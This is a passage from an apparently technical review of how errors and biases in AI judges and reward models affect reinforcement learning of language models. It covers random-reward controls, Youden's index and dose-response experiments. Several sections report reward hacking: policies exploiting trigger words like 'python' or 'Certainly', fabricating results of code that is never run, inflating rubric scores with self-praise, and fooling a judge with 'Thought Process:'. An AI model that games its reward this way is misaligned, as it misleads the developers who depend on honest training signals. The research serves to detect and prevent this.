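A policy might give the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre answer 20% of the time, and one of a very large number of bad answers the rest of the time. Under the rewards that Shang and colleagues use in their simulations, the true values of these answers are 1, 0.8 and −1. The comparison is between a perfect judge and one that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1.

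| Answer | Starting probability | Perfect judge's reward | Starting rate | Mistaken judge's reward | Starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | 0.016 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 20% | 0.8 | 0.284 | −1 | −0.004 |
| Each bad answer | Close to 0 | −1 | Close to 0 | −1 | Close to 0 |

With the perfect judge, V starts at −0.62, and the mediocre answer's logit grows about 18 times as fast as the best answer's. Under the equation, after 11 units of training time, the policy gives the mediocre answer about 90% of the time, and the best answer's share has fallen to about 0.1%. Progress then almost stops, because the best answer is too rare to gain much and is only 0.2 better than the mediocre one.

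With the mistaken judge, only the best answer becomes more likely. Learning is slower at first, but after about 60 units the policy gives the best answer 90% of the time. Its average true reward is then about 0.82 and still rising towards 1, while the policy trained with the perfect judge is at 0.78 and stuck just below 0.8. The mistaken judge can't tell the mediocre answer from the bad ones, so it is less accurate, but it trains the better policy.

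The error helps only because the mediocre answer starts out more common than the best one. It could do harm if the two answers were similar, because learning the mediocre answer might then help the policy find the best one. Other errors make little difference. For example, misjudging an answer is usually harmless if the policy almost never writes it, or if the answer isn't one of the best and its score stays below the policy's average.

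Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that met both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. The finding may matter for rubric-based rewards, which give partial credit. But partial credit can be essential when a model almost never writes a fully correct answer, because it would otherwise receive no useful reward.

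The theory also suggests a better way to measure accuracy. Shang and colleagues tested a measure that ignores a wrong ranking if the judge scores all the worse answers below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to reinforce them. They trained each of four language models with 13 reward models, running each combination three times, and used another reward model's scores as the ground truth. The new measure usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4, and in some settings the correlations were negative.

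## Would the policy have improved without the judge's information?

In the ablation by Lai and colleagues, the policy scored higher after training with each of the six judges than before. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the judge's effect from the other effects of training. A policy may learn to put its answer where the grader checks for it, stop repeating itself, or rely more on a method it already favoured. Some of these changes can happen under any reward that continues to update the policy.

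An extra run with an uninformative reward separates the two. If B is accuracy before training, and j₀ is again judge j with its information destroyed, then

Y(j) − B = [Y(j₀) − B] + [Y(j) − Y(j₀)]

The first bracket is the gain under an uninformative reward, and the second is the gain from the judge's information. In the invented mathematics example, all 4 points of judge j's gain are in the first bracket.

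### Random rewards that raised accuracy

The first bracket can make up most of the total. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, and changed only the reward rule. They tested the trained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The untrained model solved 49.4% of them.

| Reward | An answer earned the reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
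|---|---|---|
| True | it matched the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matched the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matched a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it put something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Training with the true reward improved the score by 7.7 points more than training with the random reward, a difference of fewer than 40 of the 500 problems. Without the random-reward run, a developer would have credited the answer key with almost four times as much improvement. An AI judge marking the same answers is unlikely to be more accurate than the answer key, so a 20-point gain after training this model with a judge would not be evidence that the judge can recognise a correct solution.

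Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, gained little from random rewards or got worse, and the two OLMo models improved substantially only with true rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists two further experiments in which the rewards were uninformative on average (a Youden's index of zero) and the policy learned nothing. A team therefore can't rely on random-reward results from another model and has to run the control on its own.

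### Why would random rewards help?

The result is puzzling because GRPO's advantages average zero. A reward assigned by coin toss is as likely to lower an answer's probability as to raise it, so the policy should drift without improving.

Shao and colleagues suspect that random rewards affect the policy through clipping, the rule that stops one batch of rewards from moving the policy very far. Clipping ignores an update that would move a token's probability further outside the permitted band, but keeps one that would bring it back. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. With a band of 20% either way, its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The token can leave the band only by falling, and once it is outside, clipping keeps only the updates that raise it. A token at 0.5 can leave in either direction,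 so the updates roughly cancel. Random rewards would then strengthen whatever the policy already does most of the time.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B included Python code in 65% of its answers, although nothing executed the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. During training with random rewards, the share with code rose as high as 95.6%. If each kind of answer had kept its accuracy, this change alone would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half the gain. Shao and colleagues also made the untrained model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, which raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

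To test the clipping explanation, they disabled clipping in three ways, and random rewards stopped producing reliable gains. But the unclipped runs varied so much between seeds that some improved a lot by chance, so the ablation doesn't show that clipping is necessary. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derive a bound on the clipping effect and conclude that the effect is too small to be a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy's answers less varied, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate.

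Wu and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to contaminated benchmarks. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, both models' completion rates were zero. Random rewards might therefore help the model retrieve answers it had memorised, a hypothesis that *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) shares. To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. True rewards improved the same Qwen model steadily on these, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain.

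Memorisation probably explains part of the MATH-500 result, but the clean test also replaced competition problems with long arithmetic, and its true reward gave partial credit for near misses. Random rewards have also worked where memorised answers are an unlikely cause. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, though not on the other tasks. That model almost never wrote code, so a habit of writing Python isn't necessary for such gains either.

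Part of the original gain also came from a low starting score. The untrained Qwen model does worse on MATH-500 when the questions are in the official chat template. According to Wu and colleagues, training with the template mostly restored the accuracy the model already had without one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, arguing that training should at least beat prompting the untrained model well.

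Chen and colleagues propose model strength as the explanation. Random rewards do damage when they reinforce wrong answers, and a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers. The researchers report gains in Llama models as well as Qwen ones. Their explanation accounts better for why strong models are not harmed than for why they improve.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the strength explanation by fixing the answers in advance. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, after the developers had switched to more selective, task-focused data. In 16 paired runs, both checkpoints learned from the same stored answers with the same coin-toss rewards. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier one gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With answers written by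 the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 and the later one gained 13.7. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was identical within each pair, so it can't explain why the later checkpoint gained more. Something about the model being trained must also matter.

The dispute is still open, and more than one mechanism may be at work. A team evaluating a judge doesn't have to settle it, because clipping, better use of the template and retrieval of memorised answers can all occur in the control run too, if it has the same starting policy, algorithm, prompts and test.

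### Random rewards as a probe of latent ability

Mao and colleagues turn the puzzle into a measuring instrument. If a model improves although its rewards contain no information about correctness, it must already have had most of what it needed. They prove that the rewards contain none when each one is an independent coin toss. With R for the reward, C for the answer's correctness, X for the question and H for everything that happened earlier in training,

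I(R; C | H, X) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Replacing the answer key with any other would leave the distribution of training runs unchanged. The guarantee also requires that nobody use the answer key to decide when to stop or which run to keep. A team that reports its best coin-toss checkpoint on the test has let information about correctness back in.

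They applied the probe to OLMo-2 at different points in its development, using newly generated school arithmetic problems. Early in pre-training, true rewards raised accuracy by 0.4 points on average and random rewards by 0.5. By the end of pre-training, the gains were 79.5 points with true rewards and 4.3 with random rewards. Shortly after the change of data, random rewards alone raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from a starting accuracy of 13.5%. Because the problems were new, the model could not have memorised their answers, though it may have trained on similar problems in the later data.

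The same reward's information therefore went from adding nothing to adding about 75 points as the model developed. The split depends on both the reward and the policy, so a judge that adds nothing to one policy may still add a lot to another.

The 26.8-point average also combines two very different outcomes. Four of the eight runs finished between 59% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, close to where they started. Across 12 checkpoints from this later stage, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. A single control run could give almost any value for the first bracket, and the best of several runs would overstate it.

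In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%.

### Choosing the uninformative reward

A coin toss is the simplest control, but it differs from a judge in more than the information it provides. The four answers in the earlier group scored 8, 6, 6 and 4. Suppose that they have 250, 400, 300 and 200 words, that only the first three put their result in the required box, and that the judge gave 9 to all four answers to a second question. The table shows one possible outcome of each control for the first group.

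| Reward | Rewards for answers 1–4 | GRPO advantages | What the control removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores | 8, 6, 6, 4 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | Nothing |
| Coin toss | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 | All information, and the judge's pattern of ties and gaps |
| Shuffled within the group | 6, 4, 8, 6 | 0, −1.41, 1.41, 0 | Which answer earned which score |
| Shuffled across prompts | 9, 4, 9, 6 | 0.94, −1.41, 0.94, −0.47 | Also which scores belong to which prompt |
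| Length only | 6, 8, 6, 4 | 0, 1.41, 0, −1.41 | Everything except a preference for length |
| Format only | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 | Everything except a preference for the box |
| Reversed (10 − score) | 2, 4, 4, 6 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | Nothing, but every preference changes direction |

Shuffling within the group keeps the same four scores, including the two tied sixes, so their average and spread don't change. The updates therefore stay the same size, but which answer receives each one is random. Over many shuffles, each answer's average advantage is zero. Shuffling is the closest match to the judge and the natural choice for j₀.

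Shuffling does preserve which groups have tied scores. The second group's scores are all 9, so they produce no update before or after shuffling. If the judge tends to give ties on questions that are too easy to teach anything, its ties filter those questions out of training, and the shuffled run keeps that benefit.

Shuffling scores across prompts removes the choice of questions, but it also breaks up ties. In the example, the second group gets scores of 8, 6, 9 and 9, which produce an update where the judge's own scores would not have. The control may therefore train on many more groups than the run that used the judge's scores. Coin-toss rewards have the same problem, since all four rewards in a group match only one time in eight. A team can remove the choice of questions and keep the ties by moving whole sets of four scores from one prompt to another.

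Length-only and format-only rewards carry some information, so they test whether the judge does better than a crude rule. This matters because many judges favour long, tidy answers. The length control in the table reassigns the judge's four scores to the answers in order of length, so it also produces the same number of ties. If this control trains an equally good policy, the judge's other preferences added nothing measurable. A format reward can also teach something useful, such as following instructions, so subtracting its gain may remove part of the improvement that a good judge should be credited with.

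If a judge's information is useful, training on its reversed scores should make the policy worse. When Wu and colleagues reversed the true reward in their arithmetic experiment, performance collapsed quickly. If a policy improves under both a judge's scores and their reversal, something other than the judge's preferences is probably raising the policy's accuracy. The incorrect reward in *Spurious Rewards* rewarded only answers that matched a particular wrong result, so it was not a reversal. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of those results were close to the correct answer, and that an answer had to be complete and readable to match.

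### A judge that gives every answer the same score

A constant reward removes the policy's updates along with the judge's information, so it can't show what updates without that information would have done. Shao and colleagues confirmed that a reward of zero for every answer left their model unchanged. When they rewarded one answer in a thousand at random, the answers within almost every group still received the same reward, but the model eventually improved about as much as when each answer had a 50% chance of being rewarded.

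The same arithmetic applies to a real judge that can't separate a policy's answers, even when its score is only one part of the reward. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a planner, a model that writes out reasoning for a second model with fixed weights to turn into a program. Half the reward came from testing the program. The other half was a judge's score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raised the second model's chance of success. Let qᵢ be that chance with reasoning i and q₀ the chance without any. If the judge gives every piece of reasoning in a group the same score c, the expected reward is

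0.5(1 + c)·qᵢ − 0.5c·q₀

The constant last term and the common factor 0.5(1 + c) have no effect in GRPO, so the ranking is the same as the tests alone would have given, whether c is high or low. Shuffling identical scores also changes nothing, so the second bracket of the split is exactly zero for this judge.

Their own prompted judge came close to this case, giving the top score to 573 of 600 logged samples. The planner trained with it passed 51.5% of the coding tests, compared with 52.3% when the reward came from the tests alone, a difference of about nine items in 1,228. With a reward model trained to separate sound from flawed reasoning about the same problem, the planner passed 54.9%. Gupta and Joshi note that tied groups are common even with a correct checker, so a team should count them before running a control.

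### When the two parts interact

The split always adds up, but the two brackets may not be separate causes. Suppose strengthening a habit would by itself let the policy solve 20 extra problems, and the judge's information would by itself let it solve 25, with 18 problems in common. Together they would let it solve 27. The split assigns 20 of these to training in general and 7 to the judge's information. Counting the information first would assign 25 to the information and 2 to training in general. A developer deciding whether to pay for the judge should use 7, because the policy could gain the other 20 without it. But 7 would be a poor estimate of what the judge could do for a policy without that habit.

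Something similar may have happened in *Spurious Rewards*. The share of answers containing code kept rising with random rewards, but with true rewards it rose sharply and then fell as the model became better at solving problems in words. The two runs ended 7.7 points apart but had partly learned different things. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from every answer that contained the word "python", format rewards no longer improved the model, but true rewards still did.

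The split also depends on when training stops. Random rewards work more slowly than true ones, so the gap between them was 13.2 points after 150 steps and 7.7 after 300. Format rewards were ahead of random rewards at 150 steps but behind them at 300.

An uninformative reward can also make the policy worse, which inflates the second bracket. At the OLMo-2 checkpoint where random rewards lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on average, the information from a judge that raised accuracy by 1 point would appear to have contributed 12.8 points. The judge would have protected the policy from bad updates without improving it much, and readers could see this only if a report gave both brackets.

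## How does training respond to known errors in the judge's signal?

Shuffling a judge's scores destroys all of their information, while adding errors at a chosen rate destroys a known share of it. Researchers can train one copy of the policy at each error rate in a dose-response experiment, much as a drug trial compares several doses. If the judge's information causes the improvement, more error should mean less improvement, and theory can predict the curve relating the two in advance. Chance can easily produce a difference between two runs, but it is less likely to produce the whole predicted curve.

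Researchers can set an error rate exactly only if they know which answers are correct. Most of these experiments therefore corrupt an answer key or a set of software tests, so applying their results to AI judges requires a further inference.

### From error rates to a prediction

Suppose a judge gives each answer a reward R of 1 (pass) or 0 (fail), and let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The false positive rate, a, is the share of wrong answers that the judge passes. The false negative rate, b, is the share of correct answers that it fails. The expected reward is then 1 − b for a correct answer and a for a wrong one, and the difference is

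J = E[R | C = 1] − E[R | C = 0] = 1 − a − b

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It ranges from −1, for a judge that gets every verdict wrong, to 1, for a perfect judge. J differs from accuracy: if 90% of a policy's answers are correct, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate but has a J of zero.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives that, in GRPO with a large group, the expected advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, √(q(1 − q)), and q is the share of answers that pass.

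If a policy is correct 40% of the time and the judge has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%, then J = 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. The judge passes 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40% of the answers, so the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is 0.49. The gap in expected advantage between correct and incorrect answers is J/σ = 1.02. A perfect judge would also pass 40% of the answers, but the gap would be 2.04. The policy should therefore learn about half as fast at first with the imperfect judge.

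Rad and colleagues describe training by the probability p of a wrong answer. With η for the learning rate,

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer and accuracy approaches 100%. Errors change how long this takes but not where it ends.
- If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving on average, as in the analysis of coin-toss rewards.
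- If J is below zero, accuracy falls towards zero.

The result assumes that the errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, that the policy sometimes gets the question right, and that training can continue indefinitely without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

### Random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python code with various amounts of random error in the rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below. The experiment is weaker evidence that errors leave the final accuracy unchanged. Gupta and Joshi report that, at J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when false negatives were more common and 14.6 when false positives were more common, compared with 20.8 without errors. Longer training might have closed these gaps, but the runs stopped after two passes through the data.

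The difference between 16.0 and 14.6 may come from σ, which depends on the mix of errors. Consider two judges with a J of 0.5, a lenient one that passes half of all wrong answers and a harsh one that fails half of all correct ones. For a policy that is correct 10% of the time, the gap in expected advantage is 1.0 with the lenient judge and 2.3 with the harsh one. These values swap for a policy that is correct 90% of the time. False positives should therefore hurt training more while a policy is weak, as this one was, and false negatives more once it is strong.

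Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found a much flatter dose-response curve. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with PPO and reversed the rewards for every answer to a random share of the questions. With no rewards reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of questions reversed, which makes J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, the peak was 72.02%. The 80% fall in J reduced the accuracy gain by only about 5%. With 50% reversed, J was zero and training failed.

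This curve fits the theory, but another of their runs suggests that it is weak evidence of the value of correct rewards. They rewarded the policy for using stock phrases such as "we know that", without checking any answers, and accuracy still peaked at 70.21% before the answers grew too long to finish. Checking the answers therefore added only 5.6 points to the peak, and corrupting that signal couldn't remove the improvement that didn't depend on it.

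The theory failed for Llama-3.1-8B. With rewards reversed on 30% of questions, J is 0.4, so the policy should have learned slowly. Instead, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak reasoning, and *Mirage or Method?* similarly links a model's tolerance of noisy rewards to how well it already fits the task. The equation for p describes the average update, but a policy that is rarely right gives training few correct answers to average over, so noise may overwhelm the signal before the signal can accumulate.

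The harm from errors also depends on how they are grouped. Lv and colleagues reversed whole questions because they expected reversals of single answers to do little harm. But according to Gupta and Joshi, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* that flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by no more than 2 points. J does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

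Lv and colleagues also varied the accuracy of a real reward model by saving it at different points in its training. They trained policies on open-ended questions using versions that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate, and GPT-4o compared the policies' answers to 200 prompts. The policy trained with the 85% version had a win rate 4 percentage points above its loss rate against the 75% policy, which is within the margin of error for 200 prompts, and 25 points above it against the 65% policy. The less accurate versions also gave less varied scores (the variance was 0.067 for the least accurate and 0.194 for the most accurate), so accuracy wasn't the only difference between the versions.

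### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random from systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. A random error depends only on whether the answer is correct, so the policy cannot cause or avoid it. A systematic error depends on some feature of the question or the answer, such as a word or a format. If the policy learns to produce a feature that earns undeserved rewards, the judge's error rate rises during training.

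They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with an exact answer, and built each kind of error into the checker. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Error in the checker | Qwen (%) | OLMo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random: passes 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random: fails 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
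| Systematic: fails correct answers in a common maths format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Systematic: passes wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Systematic: passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Systematic: passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after training with 50% false negatives. Systematic false negatives also did little harm, because the policies learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected. Systematic false positives either stopped progress early or destroyed the policy's ability. Even the policies that stopped improving early gained less than the table suggests. The untrained Qwen model scored 53.3% when it generated answers with less randomness, so much of the rise from 20.6% to 64.3% may not reflect better arithmetic.

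The two trigger words had different effects because each led the policy into a different habit. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened its answers with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Once nearly every answer passed, it had nothing left to learn from. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote code that was never run and then made up the result.

To measure this, Egashira and colleagues calculate a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would receive from a perfect checker. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the rest of their group. They tried about 60 phrases as triggers, with one training run for each. Four of them show the pattern:

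| Trigger phrase | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase that accompanied wrong answers made the policy degenerate into repeating its instructions. A rarer phrase of the same kind disappeared before it could harm the policy. Phrases that accompanied correct answers spread and stopped the policy from improving.

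J measured before training was a poor predictor of these results. The checker that passed "reason step by" started with a J of roughly 0.85, and the checker that passed half of all wrong answers at random started with 0.5, yet the first produced a far worse policy. Conversely, a checker that failed every answer in English started with a J close to zero, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

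Fewer errors can do more harm if they are systematic. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that passed near misses on both sides of the true value with one that passed them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start, but the policies trained with it finished worse, possibly because it taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

Making a trigger work less often helped, but not in proportion. When "python" produced a pass 80% of the time, Qwen's performance fell at first and then partly recovered. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word at all and learned almost normally. The starting policy also matters, since the same rule had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote the word.

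AI judges have triggers of this sort. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run with a language-model judge. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the policy's outputs in that run became the words "Thought Process:". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested model-based checkers of maths answers and found that a checker's accuracy didn't necessarily reflect its resistance to reward hacking. Simple patterns such as garbled text fooled every tested checker that writes out its verdict.

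### Known biases in a rubric judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, brought the same kind of experiment to an AI judge. Their testing environment, CHERRL, uses a language model to score answers against a rubric. A second prompt checks each answer for one chosen feature and adds a bonus if it is there:

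reward = rubric score + α × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The chosen features were specific words, blessings, self-praise and a particular layout. Researchers can track the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they can see when training starts to raise the bonus at the expense of the task.

They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (health questions), and set α to 0.5. They counted exploitation as starting at the step where the bonus had made the reward clearly diverge from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The odds ratio in the table compares answers from the first 60 steps, and a ratio above 1 means the feature was more common among successful answers. They tested the VerInstruct policies on IFBench, which measures instruction following, and the HealthBench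 policies on HealthBench.

| Dataset | Bias | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Blessings | Never | – | – |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
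| HealthBench | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Layout | Never | – | – |

Each biased run differs from the unbiased run on the same dataset only in the bonus, so the lower test scores are interventional evidence that the biases did harm. The drops range from 3.0 to 11.3 points, though chance may account for some of the smaller ones.

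The policies tended to exploit a bias sooner if its feature already correlated with success, which agrees with the results for trigger phrases. But the researchers didn't set the odds ratios, and six exploited biases are too few to separate this explanation from other differences between the features. Self-praise was the slowest to appear and did the most damage on both datasets, so a team that had stopped at step 400 would have judged it harmless. The two biases that no policy exploited may also have needed more time. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policies had little chance to discover the bonus because blessings are rare in instruction-following answers and the layout is rare in health answers.

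They also varied the size of the bonus by setting α to 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. With a larger bonus, the policies started exploiting the biases earlier but found them in the same order. The size of the bonus also had almost no effect on how fast a habit spread after that. On VerInstruct, the share of high-scoring answers with the rewarded layout took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% at all three values of α. The layout was probably hard for the model to produce, since the model succeeded in only 66% of attempts when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

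The rubric score is clean only in that it contains no added bonus. The judge that produces it presumably has its own biases, which CHERRL can't reveal. The choice of final test matters for a similar reason. The VerInstruct policy that learned to praise itself scored almost 10 points lower than the unbiased policy on IFBench, but on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it scored 10.5 to the unbiased policy's 8.5.

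### Errors already present in a test suite

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies errors already present in the tests of MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks, rather than invented ones. Each task has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass all of them. The errors are systematic, because the same wrong program passes every time.

The experiment compared two matched groups of runs, with five seeds in each group. Every run trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps. One group was rewarded for passing the original "leaky" tests, and the other for passing about 105 newer tests per task. Both groups were evaluated on 292 held-out tasks using the newer tests.

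Zhang preregistered the study, recording the hypotheses and analysis before seeing the results. The main hypothesis was that training with the leaky tests would lower held-out accuracy by less than 1.5 points. Zhang also predicted that undeserved rewards wouldn't become more common during training, and that they would be concentrated on tasks where the untrained model's wrong programs already passed.

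The results supported all three. The policies trained with the newer tests finished 0.20 points ahead, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75. The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen an improvement that the held-out tasks didn't show. On tasks that Zhang had flagged as leaky before training, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the newer tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. That share stayed roughly constant throughout training. Two other small models also stayed within the 1.5-point margin.

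The margin was wide, though, given that training raised held-out accuracy by only about 2 points in either group. With an upper bound of 0.75, the leak could still have removed roughly a third of the possible gain. The leak also rewarded fewer wrong programs than the newer tests suggest. Zhang inspected all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed those tests and could confirm that only 48% were wrong. Many of the others failed because of problems such as invalid test inputs or time limits, so the newer tests had errors too.

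These systematic errors did little harm, whereas "python" ruined a policy. Zhang's exploratory analysis suggests that the errors had no common trigger for the policy to learn. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and on the task that produced the most confirmed cases, all 55 were different. Samples from the untrained models already contained the same kinds of mistake. A systematic error is dangerous mainly when the policy can discover a habit that earns rewards across many tasks, and a gap in one task's tests doesn't provide such a habit.

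### What a dose-response curve can establish

A team can run this kind of experiment on its own judge without labelling individual answers. If the team flips each pass or fail verdict with probability e, an answer's expected reward changes from r to e + (1 − 2e)r. This multiplies J and every difference in expected reward by 1 − 2e. Flipping 25% of verdicts halves J, flipping 50% makes the reward uninformative, and flipping more than 50% reverses it.

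If the policy's gain, as measured by a gold evaluator, shrinks as the error rate e grows and reaches the level of an uninformative reward at 50%, this is good evidence that the judge's verdicts caused the extra gain. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the verdicts may have contributed nothing, or training may have lasted long enough for even a weak signal to reach the same result.

The same formula shows why random flips reveal little about a judge's systematic errors. If the judge gives a wrong answer containing some trigger the same reward as a correct answer, the two rewards remain equal on average at every value of e. The noise slows both reward hacking and learning to answer correctly. That a policy can tolerate 40% random flips is therefore no reason to train it with a judge that is wrong 40%, or even 10%, of the time.

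A team can find out whether a cheaper judge is good enough only by exposing the policy to the errors that judge makes, either by training with it or by adding its known biases to a better judge. The team should also measure the judge's false positive rate on the policy's own answers as training proceeds. Random errors keep this rate constant, so a steady rise suggests the policy has found an error it can exploit. Results from other teams are a limited guide, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

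## How can judges be assigned at random, and how many runs does it take?

Matched runs share their code, prompts and settings, but someone still has to choose each run's seed, machine and week on the cluster. If a team trains four policies with judge j in March and four with judge k in April, with a software update in between, the comparison mixes the judges' effect with the update's. Such details can affect a policy more than the choice of judge does. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the estimated limit of the policy's pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. By comparison, the policies trained with nine Tulu-based judges differed by only 1.2 points.

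Experimenters can assign judges at random by listing the eight slots (each a seed, a machine and a start date) and randomly drawing four for judge j. Judge k gets the other four, so a good slot is as likely to help j as k.

The random draw also justifies a permutation test, which needs no assumption about how results vary between runs. There are 70 ways to choose four slots out of eight. If the choice of judge made no difference, all 70 would be equally likely, and the four runs with j would beat all four runs with k in only one of them. Complete separation in either direction therefore has a probability of 2/70, or 2.9%. With three runs per judge there are only 20 possible draws, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 10% and the test cannot reach the usual 5% threshold.

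Assigning judges at random doesn't prevent people from favoring one judge afterwards, such as by tuning its settings for longer or reporting its best checkpoint. The team has to make choices like tuning time and checkpoint selection before the assignment, or leave them to someone who sees only anonymous run labels.

### What to randomise

Whole training runs are the cleanest unit to randomize, though they are expensive. Each run has its own weights, so the judge in one run can't affect the policy in another, and the difference in average results between runs with judge j and runs with judge k directly estimates E[Y(j) − Y(k)].

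Randomising prompts within a single run requires fewer runs than assigning one judge to each run, but it violates the assumption that one prompt's outcome doesn't depend on another prompt's judge. In this design, judge j scores half the prompts, judge k scores the other half, and the team compares the policy's improvement on the two halves. Every update changes the same weights, so what the policy learns from j's prompts also affects its answers to k's.

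Suppose training entirely with judge j would raise accuracy by 6 points and training entirely with judge k would raise it by 2, so the true effect of using j instead of k is 4 points. Suppose also that a quarter of the improvement on each prompt comes from training on that prompt and three quarters comes from training on the other prompts, which are split equally between the two judges.

| Judge scoring the prompt | Gain from the prompt itself | Gain from the other prompts | Total |
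|---|---|---|---|
| j | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | 0.75 × 4 = 3.0 | 4.5 |
| k | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 0.75 × 4 = 3.0 | 3.5 |

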